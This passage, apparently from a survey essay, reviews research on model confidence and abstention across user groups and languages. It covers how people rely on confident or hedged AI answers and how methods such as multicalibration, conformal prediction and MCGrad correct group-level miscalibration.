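Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, where the confidence threshold helped every group, rejecting half of the answers raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

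Jones and colleagues tested whether the gap had to widen because one group started out behind. They compared real classifiers with a reference that accepts the same number of right and wrong answers but picks them at random, without regard to group. In the example above, about 18% of the accepted answers for atypical users would be wrong under this reference, rather than 30%. The real classifiers did substantially worse than the reference on the worst groups, so relying on their confidence favoured the groups they already served well.

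### Margins and the 50% condition

The explanation uses the *margin* of an answer, which is its confidence with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. For a choice between two options, Jones and colleagues measure confidence as

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where p is the probability the model gives its answer. A probability of 50% gives a confidence of 0, 88% gives 1 and 98% gives 2. With a threshold τ, the system sends out right answers with a margin of at least τ and wrong answers with a margin of −τ or less. It defers everything in between. If F(τ) is the share of a group's answers with a margin below τ, the accuracy of the accepted answers is

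$$A(\tau) = \frac{1-F(\tau)}{F(-\tau) + 1 - F(\tau)}$$

Jones and colleagues prove a rule for groups whose margins are symmetric around their average and meet a mild condition on shape, as a bell curve does. If the model's accuracy on the group is at least 50% before abstention, raising the threshold never lowers its accuracy on the cases it still answers. If the accuracy starts below 50%, raising the threshold never improves it.

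A bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ shows why. At confidence τ, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones is

$$\frac{f(\tau)}{f(-\tau)} = e^{2\mu\tau/\sigma^2}$$

When μ is positive, this ratio grows with confidence, so the most confident answers are the best ones. When μ is negative, it shrinks, and the most confident answers are the worst. With σ = 1, three groups would have these accuracies:

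| Average margin | No threshold | Threshold at 88% | Threshold at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 77% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 23% |

A developer who wanted to protect the last group by raising the threshold would make its accepted answers less accurate.

Groups above 50% accuracy can still fall further behind. A small threshold helps the worst group as much as the random reference would only if that group has enough doubtful answers for the system to reject. If its error rate is three times that of the others, it needs at least three times their density of answers near 50% confidence. Groups rarely meet this condition in Jones and colleagues' simulations. When two groups' margins form bell curves of equal width, the less accurate group does no better than the reference at any threshold. The chest X-rays come close to this case.

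The 50% rule is unreliable when its assumptions don't hold. In Waterbirds and the X-rays, the worst groups' accuracy started above 50% but rose and then fell, because their margins were lopsided. The rule also fails for language models on questions with four options. In Grimbly's African-language tests, right answers still tended to have slightly higher confidence than wrong ones, although accuracy was 31% to 40%.

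Because the study defines groups partly by the right answer, even a perfectly calibrated model can show the pattern found in CelebA. Suppose a model labels 950 of 1,000 men "not blond" with 96% confidence and 50 "blond" with 60% confidence, and its accuracy matches its confidence in both cases. There are then 38 blond men among the 950 and 30 among the 50, so the model is right about 44% of blond men. If only answers with at least 80% confidence are accepted, accuracy rises from 94.2% to 96% for men as a whole but falls to zero for blond men. The kidney patients in the dosing example are a similar group, since the standard answer is wrong for all of them.

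### Training for equal accuracy first

If large gaps in accuracy lead to large gaps after abstention, closing the accuracy gaps first should help. Jones and colleagues tried this with group DRO, a training method that minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest loss, rather than the average loss over everyone. The resulting models had much more similar accuracies across groups. Raising the confidence threshold then improved accuracy for the worst group on all five datasets. The rate of improvement roughly matched the random reference, though accuracy still fell slightly short of it on Waterbirds and the X-rays.

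The method needs group labels during training. It worked because it made the groups' margins similar, and equal accuracy does not guarantee similar margins. For example, the training methods that T.Y.S.S and Chowdhury tried on Chinese court cases narrowed the gaps in accuracy but not in ranking quality.

### One threshold in 51 languages

For language models, a shared threshold can cost a group time even when it costs little accuracy. Yao and colleagues applied a single threshold of 0.9 to their 1,000 voice-assistant requests in 51 languages, following a plan they had written in advance:

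| | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handled automatically: English / Swahili / Javanese | 59% / 36% / 27% | 75% / 41% / 47% | 78% / 48% / 55% |
| Errors among handled requests: English / worst language | 5.1% / 8.1% | 3.6% / 7.0% | 3.6% / 8.2% |
| Right answers sent to a person, as a share of all requests: English / Swahili | 22% / 32% | 16% / 33% | 13% / 24% |
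| English lead on requests answered correctly in both languages, average | 11.2 points | 11.7 points | 8.6 points |

All three systems handled a smaller share of requests in each of the other 50 languages than in English. Some of this gap is appropriate, because the systems are also less accurate in most of those languages. The last row controls for accuracy by comparing only requests that a system got right in both languages. The share handled was still higher in English in every comparison, and for gpt-6-luna the gap ranged from 2 points (Japanese) to 37 points (Javanese).

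Speakers of other languages who got an automatic response could trust it nearly as much as English speakers could. But they more often had to wait for a person when the system already had the right answer. Yao and colleagues did not measure how long they waited or how well the reviewers did. If a company has few reviewers who read Javanese, the wait could be long.

On a harder task, accuracy suffered instead. When gpt-6-luna judged whether one sentence follows from another in 15 languages, the share of wrong answers above the same confidence threshold reached 29% in Urdu, the highest of the 15. On exam questions, Grimbly could answer fewer than 8% on average if its error rate was held to the English level.

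Yao and colleagues also tested a threshold that a developer with only English data might choose. They took the lowest threshold that kept errors within 5% on English requests, which was 0.74, and applied it to every language. On new requests, the error rate exceeded 5% in 12 of the 51 languages and reached 11% in Albanian, while English had no errors. But each language had only 67 new requests, and thresholds fitted to each language's own data also produced error rates above 5% in 17 languages. Much of the variation may therefore be chance, and the 12 failures are weak evidence against the English threshold.

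Translating every request into English before classifying it helped more, reducing the average English lead to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. gpt-6-luna then handled 58% of Swahili requests, up from 36%, but the error rate among those it handled rose from 5.8% to 7.1%. The non-English requests had themselves been translated from English, which could have made translating them back easy, but the improvement remained when Yao and colleagues left out the translations that reproduced the English wording.

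### What readers take from an answer

Most chatbots do not show a confidence score, so users have to judge an answer from its wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information about a model's confidence is lost when people see only its wording. They showed 301 US residents questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

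Confidence read from the models' own probabilities had a ranking quality of 0.75 to 0.78, while readers' estimates, based on the models' ordinary explanations, reached only 0.59 to 0.60. Readers also overestimated how often the models were right. The choice of questions may explain part of this overestimate. The researchers spread the questions over all confidence levels, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, and readers who expected the models' usual performance would guess too high.

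Longer explanations raised readers' confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Explicit wording worked better. Readers trusted an explanation less when it began with "I am not sure", and their ranking and calibration both improved when the wording matched the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues estimated this improvement from answers they had already collected, using only those whose wording happened to match the model's confidence.

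Knowing when to doubt the model did not help readers answer better, however. When readers chose a different answer from the model's on the multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. The readers had no other source of knowledge. Wording that matches the model's confidence score can also mislead when the score is wrong. A model with 95% confidence in the standard dose will write "I am sure" to the kidney patient, even if that dose is wrong for them.

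### The same hedge in another language

Readers' reactions to a phrase also depend on the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese. They saw hard geography questions with only the start of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer. Each person did this in English and in the other language.

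The researchers then multiplied how often people relied on phrases that express certainty by how often GPT-4o was wrong when it used such phrases on exam questions:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on a certain-sounding reply | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o was wrong when it sounded certain | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Estimated reliance on a wrong answer | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

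People relied on certain-sounding replies less in French and German than in English, which offset part of the higher error rate, but they relied on them more in Japanese. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, where 59% of its phrases expressed weak certainty, but people gave those hedges less weight than the English ones. A developer who judged the Japanese version by its number of hedges would think it safer than it is.

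The last row is a rough estimate because it assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often, and it combines reliance measured on geography questions with errors measured on exam questions. It also covers only replies that sound certain, which are a minority in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues tested no less-resourced languages, so we don't yet know how a Yoruba speaker, for example, would read a model's hedges. They also note that people rely even more on replies with no marker of certainty, which is how models usually write.

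### When the advice is wrong every time

Atypical users may get a wrong answer to every question on a certain subject. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, created this situation by choosing questions that the model Step 3.5 Flash almost always got wrong. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them.

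In one experiment, 44% of the responses from people without AI were "I don't know" or something equivalent, compared with 3% among people who could consult the model. In the experiments without payment for accuracy, people with access to AI got 9.2% of the questions right, while those without it got 27.5% right. The model's advice must therefore have led some people to give up right answers they would otherwise have reached. The researchers measured confidence in one experiment, where it averaged 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without.

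In some conditions, people gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. With money at stake, those with access to AI consulted it less and got more answers right. In one experiment, their share of right answers rose from 10% to 17%. They still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. This was also true when the advice appeared automatically. In that version, with no money at stake, the refusal rate was 35% without AI and 1% with it.

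The participants saw no confidence score, so the experiments do not show whether "20% sure" beside an answer would have restored their caution. Marcoccia and colleagues also point out that they did not test advice that is usually right. Most atypical users will have had many good answers from the same chatbot before they get a bad one.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that case. Participants answered science, logic and probability questions, then discussed five of them with an AI model. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and measured its influence in the fifth. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, the model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that had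 always been wrong 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned to distrust a model that was wrong every time.

A good record also made people vulnerable to the model's mistakes. In the first experiment, 24 participants saw the model argue for the right answer four times before it argued for a wrong one. Their confidence then moved towards the wrong answer by 46 points on average, about as much as confidence moved towards the model's answer among all participants whose model was always right. The sample is small, but a kidney patient who has had months of good advice is in much the same position.

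### Are atypical users better placed to notice?

Atypical users may know something about their case that the model's answer does not reflect. A tenant in Glasgow, for example, may recognise that an answer describes English law. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a test of leading chatbots by the British fact-checking charity, found that several models presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A reader who knows that the rules differ has a reason to check the answer, however confident the chatbot sounds.

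People find it harder to notice that a confident answer is wrong for them when they do not know that their circumstance matters. Feedback may also come late or never. A patient on the wrong dose may feel unwell weeks later and blame the illness, and a tenant who gives up a valid claim may never learn that it was valid. Jones, Wong and colleagues found that people learned to distrust a bad adviser only when they saw the right answers. Deferral has a similar problem. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) notes that users without timely feedback cannot tell whether an answer the system withheld would have helped them.

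There is some evidence on expertise, which is the nearest thing researchers have studied, and it gives little reason to expect that knowing more about a subject is enough:

- In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were no better at judging the model's answers. With GPT-3.5, their ranking quality was 0.600, against 0.579 for the others, a difference that could be chance.
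- *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compares experienced tutors with lay participants on tutoring decisions. When participants saw only the AI's label, tutors were wrong on 20.6% of the cases where the AI was right, and lay participants on 13.4%.
- In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studies teams that answer questions with AI help, skill at answering did not predict skill at using the AI. Strong teams could ignore good advice, and weak teams could follow bad advice.

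The teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* adopted a wrong AI answer in only 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. But when one system gave the same wrong answer as the team, the team failed to accept correct advice 64.5% of the time. Someone with kidney disease who already believes that the standard dose is safe could likewise fail to accept correct advice, because the chatbot confirms that belief.

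Knowing a subject is different from knowing one's own circumstances, though, and none of these studies compares people for whom the usual answer is right with people for whom it is wrong. A direct test could show residents of England and Scotland the same answer about tenancy law, correct only for England, with different levels of confidence. Comparing how often Scottish residents reject the answer with how often English residents wrongly reject it would show whether atypical users notice errors. Repeating the comparison at each confidence level would show whether a confidence score helps or hinders them.

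## Correcting confidence for groups that can be named

If a developer knows for which groups a model's confidence is misleading, and can tell which group each question comes from, the simplest remedy is to recalibrate each group separately, using marked answers from that group alone. For the model whose confidence was 0.90 for everyone, this would change the score to 0.94 for typical users and 0.54 for atypical ones. Grimbly did the same for each African language. Liu and Wu (2024) point out in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* that separate recalibration is enough if no case belongs to more than one group.

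### Where separate corrections break down

Groups often overlap. Take 1,000 marked answers that all have a confidence of 0.80. Some of the questions are medical, some are in Swahili and some are both:

| Kind of question | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 600 | 80% |
| In Swahili, not medical | 100 | 80% |
| Medical, not in Swahili | 200 | 90% |
| Medical and in Swahili | 100 | 60% |

Overall, 80% of the answers are right. The share is 70% for Swahili questions and 80% for medical ones, so correcting each group separately would lower the confidence score to 0.70 for Swahili questions and leave it at 0.80 for medical ones. A medical question in Swahili could get either score, but both are too high because the model answers fewer than 70% of those questions correctly.

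The developer could treat every combination of properties as its own group, but ten yes-or-no properties make 1,024 combinations. Estimating an accuracy near 80% to within 5 points takes 246 marked answers per combination, or about 252,000 in total. Small groups are a problem even when they don't overlap, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues found when they used a separate temperature for each skin tone.

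The system also needs information about group membership when it answers. A hospital may have a patient's age on file, but a chatbot often has no information about its user. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that singling out groups by a sensitive trait can be illegal in some contexts, even when the information is available. But ignoring the trait can make the score worse, as in their example of a company that predicts genetic disorders. Tay-Sachs disease is rare in general but much more common among Ashkenazi Jews, so a prediction that leaves out ancestry would be too low for them.

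### Multicalibration by hand

Multicalibration handles overlapping groups by requiring calibration within every group at once. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow a tolerance α, so at each confidence level, a group's average chance of a right answer must be within α of the stated confidence. They exempt up to a share α of each group because some confidence levels contain too few cases to check.

They reach this state by correcting one error at a time. In the version that Detommaso and colleagues give, the steps are:

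1. Round every score to a grid, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
2. For each group and confidence level, subtract confidence from accuracy. Square the difference and multiply it by the share of all answers that are in that group and at that level.
3. Find the group and level with the largest result, and add the difference to the scores of those answers.
4. Round again and return to step 2. Stop when no group's results add up to more than α.

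Here is the procedure on the 1,000 answers, with three groups in the collection: Swahili questions, medical questions and all questions.

| Largest error | Neither | Swahili only | Medical only | Both | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.160 |
| Swahili at 0.80: 70% right | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.158 |
| Medical at 0.80: 90% right | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.156 |
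| Medical at 0.70: 60% right | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.155 |
| Swahili at 0.70: 80% right | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.154 |

Confidence on medical questions was calibrated at the start only because opposite errors cancelled. Once the Swahili correction moves some of these questions to 0.70, the errors no longer cancel, and the procedure corrects them too. That leaves confidence on the non-medical Swahili questions 10 points too low, which requires a fourth correction.

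Each correction lowers the Brier score by exactly the result from step 2. The first lowers it by 0.2 × 0.10² = 0.002. Since the score cannot fall below zero, the procedure must end, and Detommaso and colleagues give a limit of 4/α² rounds. Because every correction lowers the score, multicalibration, unlike equal error rates, does not conflict with accurate prediction.

The guarantee covers only the groups in the collection. The procedure corrected medical questions in Swahili in this example only by luck. Suppose the model had 80% confidence in every answer and was right on 90% of 100 Swahili-only questions, 90% of 100 medical-only questions and 70% of 100 questions that were both. Its accuracy would be 80% on Swahili questions overall and 80% on medical questions overall, so the procedure would correct neither group, and the model would remain 10 points overconfident on medical questions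 in Swahili. To extend the guarantee to those questions, the developer has to add them to the collection as a separate group.

### What the guarantee promises a small group

In the version by Detommaso and colleagues, the average squared calibration error within a group must satisfy

$$\text{squared error in the group} < \frac{\alpha}{\text{the group's share of all answers}}$$

With α = 0.01, this permits:

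| Group's share | Squared error permitted | Typical size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 | 10 points |
| 25% | 0.04 | 20 points |
| 4% | 0.25 | 50 points |
| 1% | 1 | 100 points |

Under the guarantee, a group with 1% of the answers can still have an error of 100 points, the largest possible. This is because the weighting in step 2 makes even a large error in a small group look minor. A smaller α helps in theory, but limiting the typical error to 5 points for a 1% group requires α = 0.000025. The grid then has 40,000 confidence levels, too many for any realistic set of marked answers to fill.

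Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give every group the same tolerance, as long as it makes up at least a share γ of the population. Small groups then cost more data. The number of marked cases that is sure to be enough grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\log(\text{number of groups})}{\alpha^{5.5}\,\gamma^{1.5}}$$

Going from 1,000 to 2,000 groups raises the number of samples needed by only 10%. Halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by 45. These are worst-case figures, but they show that covering many large groups takes little data compared with scoring one small group accurately.

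*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) reduces the need for fully marked data. One of its methods needs only a sample of right answers, a set of unmarked answers and the overall accuracy. In the example above, 60 of the 800 right answers, or 7.5%, are to medical questions in Swahili. With an overall accuracy of 80%, these make up 0.80 × 7.5% = 6% of all answers. Medical questions in Swahili make up 10% of the unmarked set, so the model must be right on 60% of them. In tests on real data, such estimates could track those from fully marked data. The method assumes that the known right answers are a random sample of all right answers, which is doubtful if they come from users who chose to click "correct".

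### Groups for language models

Multicalibration began with tables of data in which columns such as age or sex define the groups. Prompts have no such columns, so Detommaso and colleagues create groups in other ways. They convert prompts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then cluster similar prompts together. They also have a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics or is ambiguous. Groups based on these questions are easier to understand than clusters, but the extra questions make every answer slower and more expensive, and the model may answer them wrongly.

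They tested four open models on six sets of questions. For confidence, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "True". With clusters as groups, the average Brier scores were:

| Question set | No correction | Ordinary recalibration | Original multicalibration | Revised multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBench | 0.324 | 0.246 | 0.259 | 0.242 |
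| MMLU | 0.305 | 0.228 | 0.252 | 0.225 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.261 | 0.236 | 0.252 | 0.236 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.476 | 0.204 | 0.305 | 0.202 |
| MathQA | 0.377 | 0.173 | 0.190 | 0.173 |
| TriviaQA | 0.280 | 0.201 | 0.208 | 0.197 |

The original algorithm did worse than ordinary recalibration on all six sets because it overfits. A group at one confidence level may contain only a handful of marked answers, and the algorithm shifts the group's scores to match them, including any variation due to chance. It also uses the same answers again to choose each correction, so it tends to pick errors that look larger than they are by chance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues had foreseen this second problem and used methods from data privacy to limit it.

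The revised version makes three changes. It corrects all of a group's answers above or below a confidence level together, so each correction uses more data. It adjusts their log-odds with two fitted numbers, as Platt scaling does, whereas the original adds a constant. It stops when the Brier score on held-out answers no longer improves, or when the next correction would use too few answers. These changes removed most of the overfitting, but the gain over ordinary recalibration was never more than 0.005.

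The Brier score is a poor test of the idea, though, because small groups hardly affect it. Detommaso and colleagues also measured calibration within 16 MMLU subjects, using groups formed from the yes-or-no questions. The revised version beat ordinary scaling in every subject, usually by a small margin. In law, the typical error was 36 points without correction, 10 with ordinary scaling and 9 with the revised version. In security, the errors were 39, 19 and 15 points. In religion, both methods left an error of about 25 points.

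Liu and Wu found a much larger benefit. They had two small models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, write biographies of 8,541 people, and used a language model to split the texts into claims and check each one. From attributes in Wikidata, a public database, they formed 77 overlapping groups, including combinations of two attributes. Their most successful method is Platt scaling with one extra number for each group:

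$$\text{new log-odds} = b + a \times \text{old score} + \sum_{g} \lambda_g \,[\text{claim belongs to group } g]$$

This correction requires fitting 79 numbers for 77 groups, far fewer than correcting each group at every confidence level would. But it guarantees only that average confidence matches accuracy in each group (the level test), not that confidence is calibrated at every confidence level. It also does not change the relative ranking of claims that belong to exactly the same groups.

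For Llama 2, the typical calibration errors, calculated as square roots of the published squared errors, were:

| Source of confidence | Worst group, no correction | All claims, Platt scaling | Worst group, Platt scaling | Worst group, with group terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with other generated biographies | 65 points | 1.5 points | 24 points | 8 points |
| Probability of "true" | 45 points | 1.9 points | 25 points | 8 points |
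| Stated rating from 1 to 5 | 26 points | 1.1 points | 26 points | 9 points |

Ordinary Platt scaling of the stated ratings made average calibration almost perfect but did not help the worst group. Liu and Wu report that one group's error was 263 times the overall error after ordinary scaling. That figure compares squared errors, and the ratio of the errors themselves is about 16. Chance also explains part of the gap, because the worst of 77 estimates tends to look worse than it is. But both methods were tested on the same groups, so the drop in the worst group's error, from about 25 points with ordinary scaling to 8 with group information, is good evidence that group information helped.

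The size of the benefit may depend on how closely the corrected groups match the tested ones. Liu and Wu corrected confidence for the same named groups they tested, while Detommaso and colleagues tested subjects that their corrected groups matched only indirectly. Correcting confidence for groups defined by clusters or yes-or-no questions helps a named group only to the extent that those groups happen to match it.

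### Prediction sets with a guarantee for each group

*Conformal prediction* replaces the single answer and its score with a set of possible answers that contains the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. It works as follows:

1. For each marked case, compute how badly the right answer fits the model's probabilities.
2. Choose a threshold that about 90% of these misfit scores do not exceed.
3. For a new case, keep every possible answer whose misfit score is within the threshold.

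If the new cases come from the same population as the marked ones, the 90% holds however poor the model is, because a poor model simply produces larger sets. But like calibration, it holds on average over everyone. The share of cases in which the set contains the right answer, which statisticians call coverage, can be lower for a particular group. (This is different from the share of questions a system answers itself.)

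Rafe and Das (2026) tested this in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*. They used no language model. A classifier built from decision trees predicted how 4,591 Americans had answered a question about the expected impact of AI, on a five-point scale from very positive to very negative. The researchers divided people into 12 groups by race and education, and repeated the experiment on 100 random splits of the data. They compared one threshold for everyone, a separate threshold for each group, and a blend of the two. Four of the groups came out like this:

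| Group | Marked cases | Confidence gap | Right answer in set: one threshold | Separate thresholds | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, college degree | 45 | +5.3 points | 86.7% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Hispanic, college degree | 63 | +11.6 points | 88.7% | 91.7% | 90.4% |
| Black, some college | 53 | +7.8 points | 92.2% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| White, high school or less | 355 | +3.5 points | 91.1% | 90.3% | 90.4% |

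Overconfidence is only loosely linked to sets that miss the right answer too often. Hispanic graduates, for whom the model was most overconfident, had the second-lowest share of sets with the right answer, which Rafe and Das take as confirmation that overconfidence leads to such misses. But the model was also quite overconfident for Black people with some college education, and their sets contained the right answer more often than promised. The confidence gap depends only on the model's top answer, while the set depends on its probabilities for all five answers.

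Rafe and Das mainly conclude that separate thresholds made things worse. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups in each split averaged 13.5 points with one threshold and 14.7 with separate ones. Much of that gap is due to chance, because each split has few test cases from the small groups. Averaged over all 100 splits, the 12 groups ranged from 86.7% to 92.3% with one threshold and from 89.7% to 93.5% with separate ones. Separate thresholds thus helped the groups that the shared threshold consistently failed, but they made the result of any single split less predictable. This is a problem for a developer, who has only one set of marked cases and cannot average over 100. With 45 marked cases, the threshold is the 42nd-smallest misfit score, so a few unusual people determine it.

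Blending each group's own threshold with the shared one is a sensible compromise, though it has no formal guarantee. The group's own threshold gets a weight of n/(n + 50), where n is the group's number of marked cases, and the shared threshold gets the rest. The group's own threshold counts for 47% among Black graduates and 88% in the largest group. With the blend, the averages ranged from 89.5% to 92.9%, and the typical difference within a split was 13.3 points, about the same as with one threshold.

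Equal coverage also doesn't make the sets equally useful. A set with all five possible answers always includes the right one but gives no information about which one it is. The average set contained 3.2 answers, and with separate thresholds the sets for Black graduates grew by 0.44 answers.

Liu and Wu applied the same idea to biographies by deleting doubtful claims until the remaining claims were all true with a chosen probability. The ordinary method met its target overall but missed it by up to 10 points in the average group. Group-aware versions reduced these errors, but not as much as they reduced calibration error. One likely reason is that each biography contains many claims but counts as only one case, which leaves less data.

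### When group information adds anything

*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) raises the strongest doubts about multicalibration. Theory suggests that such post-processing is often unnecessary. Every correction in the algorithm lowers the Brier score, so if training has already lowered the score as far as such corrections could, there are no group errors left to correct. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) develops this argument for neural networks, but its proof assumes an idealised form of training.

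Hansen and colleagues tested the idea with more than 45,000 runs of multicalibration algorithms. They used five tabular datasets (such as census and credit records), two text datasets and two image datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. Their comparison is fair because every method gets the same total amount of data, so marked cases used for correction can't also be used for training.

On tabular data, multicalibration algorithms did not improve the worst group's calibration for simple neural networks. They did help models that were poorly calibrated to begin with, as well as larger image and language models, but they were very sensitive to their settings. Platt scaling and isotonic regression have no settings to choose, and they sometimes did nearly as well with much less computation.

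This evidence against multicalibration is weaker for chatbots. The theoretical argument applies to a model trained to predict the outcome in question. Developers train chatbots to continue text and to produce replies that people like, and neither goal directly rewards an accurate estimate of whether an answer is right. The language models that Hansen and colleagues tested had at most 90 million parameters and sorted comments and reviews into two classes. Correction could help even for these models, and Liu and Wu's results also suggest that it can help.

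Researchers have since tried to make the corrections less fragile. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) identifies the repeated rounding as one of the obstacles to useful algorithms. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) avoids rounding by using decision trees to learn the correction. This correction generally reduced group error, except on one dataset where the uncorrected model already had little, as Hansen and colleagues would predict.

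The largest deployment is at Meta, using the method Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MCGrad*. A developer supplies features such as age and country, without defining groups. Decision trees take these features and the model's current confidence score, and learn where the score is wrong. The method then repeats this with the corrected score as input, because correcting one region can introduce errors in another. It stops when the error on held-out data no longer falls, and leaves the model unchanged if the first round doesn't help.

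On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced the calibration error for a fixed list of groups by an average of 54%, compared with 16% for isotonic regression and 36% for the original multicalibration algorithm, which had been given the list. In live tests on 27 of Meta's models, MCGrad outperformed Platt scaling on 24. On another platform, it reduced expected calibration error (ECE) for 86% of 120 models, with a median reduction of 54%, but ECE rose by 8% or more for the worst-affected tenth. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the failures and found that most came from mistakes in how engineers had set up the data, such as using test cases from a different population.

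These results are not directly comparable with those of Hansen and colleagues, although Tax and colleagues say the two contradict each other. The public tests of MCGrad start from logistic regression, a simple model that leaves much to correct, whereas Hansen and colleagues found no benefit for simple neural networks trained on tabular data. MCGrad also improved stronger models in production, but the published figures for those models are averages over all cases, so they don't show whether confidence became more accurate for any particular group.

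MCGrad can also change how cases are ranked, because two cases with the same score can have different features. Ranking quality rose for 80% of the 120 models, though the median gain was only 0.17%. Nobody has reported a test of the method on text. A correction learned from past data can also do harm when the population changes. MCGrad works with features instead of groups because many engineers at Meta struggled to define which groups their models should protect.

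## Finding and handling groups nobody named in advance

With MCGrad, engineers don't have to define groups, but someone still has to supply features such as age and country. A model may also be overconfident on a kind of question that no auditor has thought of. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, describes a way to look for such kinds of question using only the inputs, the model's confidence, and whether each answer was right.

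### A map of confidence errors

The method defines an error at each input x. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and f(x) is the model's confidence, the error is

$$\delta(x) = \text{average of } \big(y - f(x)\big) \text{ at input } x$$

This is the confidence gap with the sign reversed, so a negative value means overconfidence. A single answer reveals little about it. At a confidence of 0.80, a right answer gives a difference of +0.20 and a wrong one gives −0.80, and both occur even when 0.80 is exactly right. The method therefore averages the differences over similar inputs and gives closer ones more weight:

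$$\hat\delta(x) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(y_i - f_i)}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = e^{-\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x_i)\|^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here φ(x) is the input's position on a map, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.

The result depends on which inputs are close together. A language model's internal representation tends to group questions by topic. Within a topic, the model may be overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others, and these errors can cancel in a local average. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar train a small network to rearrange the representation so that the local averages are as far from zero as possible. This places inputs with errors in the same direction near each other.

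Training could meet that goal uselessly by placing every input far from all the others. Each local average would then equal the answer's own difference, which is mostly chance. To prevent this, the training adds a penalty whenever the weights around an input sum to less than 20. Each batch has 1,024 answers, so an input needs roughly 2% of the batch nearby to avoid the penalty. This protects against noise but can obscure errors specific to small groups. A group with 0.1% of the answers has about one member per batch, so the penalty pushes that member towards other inputs, whose errors then dominate the average.

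The researchers tested the method on 10,000 artificial cases in three clusters. Where the model's confidence was 50%, the true probability was 27% in one cluster, 50% in the second and 73% in the third. Over all cases, the model looked almost perfectly calibrated. The method had no information about which case belonged to which cluster, but its error estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors. In a second test, the errors rose and fell in waves, and the estimates got worse mainly when the waves were both weak and close together.

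### Twelve language models on four tests

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then applied the method to twelve models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, none of them instruction-tuned. Three of the tests were exam questions: MMLU, MMLU-Pro and the medical set MedMCQA. In the fourth, HH-RLHF, the model predicts which of two replies people prefer. For each model and test, the researchers collected all inputs with an estimated error of more than 5 points into an overconfident region and an underconfident region. They then compared the worse region's calibration error, a smoothed version of ECE, with the error on the whole test:

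| Model and test | Extra error in the worse region | Extra error after shuffling the marks | Share of answers in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF | 0.135 | 0.063 | 36% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.124 | 0.025 | 41% |
| Ministral-3-14B, HH-RLHF | 0.117 | 0.000 | 18% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MedMCQA | 0.084 | 0.000 | 39% |
| Qwen3-8B, MedMCQA | 0.002 | Not tested | 20% |
| Gemma-3-12B, MedMCQA | 0.002 | Not tested | 24% |

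The third column shows how much of the extra error could be chance, since a search for a bad region tends to find one even in random data. The researchers shuffled the marks in the training data and repeated the whole search 20 times for six combinations of model and test. The extra error was always larger with the real marks than with the shuffled ones, but for Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF, chance produced almost half of it. Repeated runs on the real marks gave similar maps, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.98.

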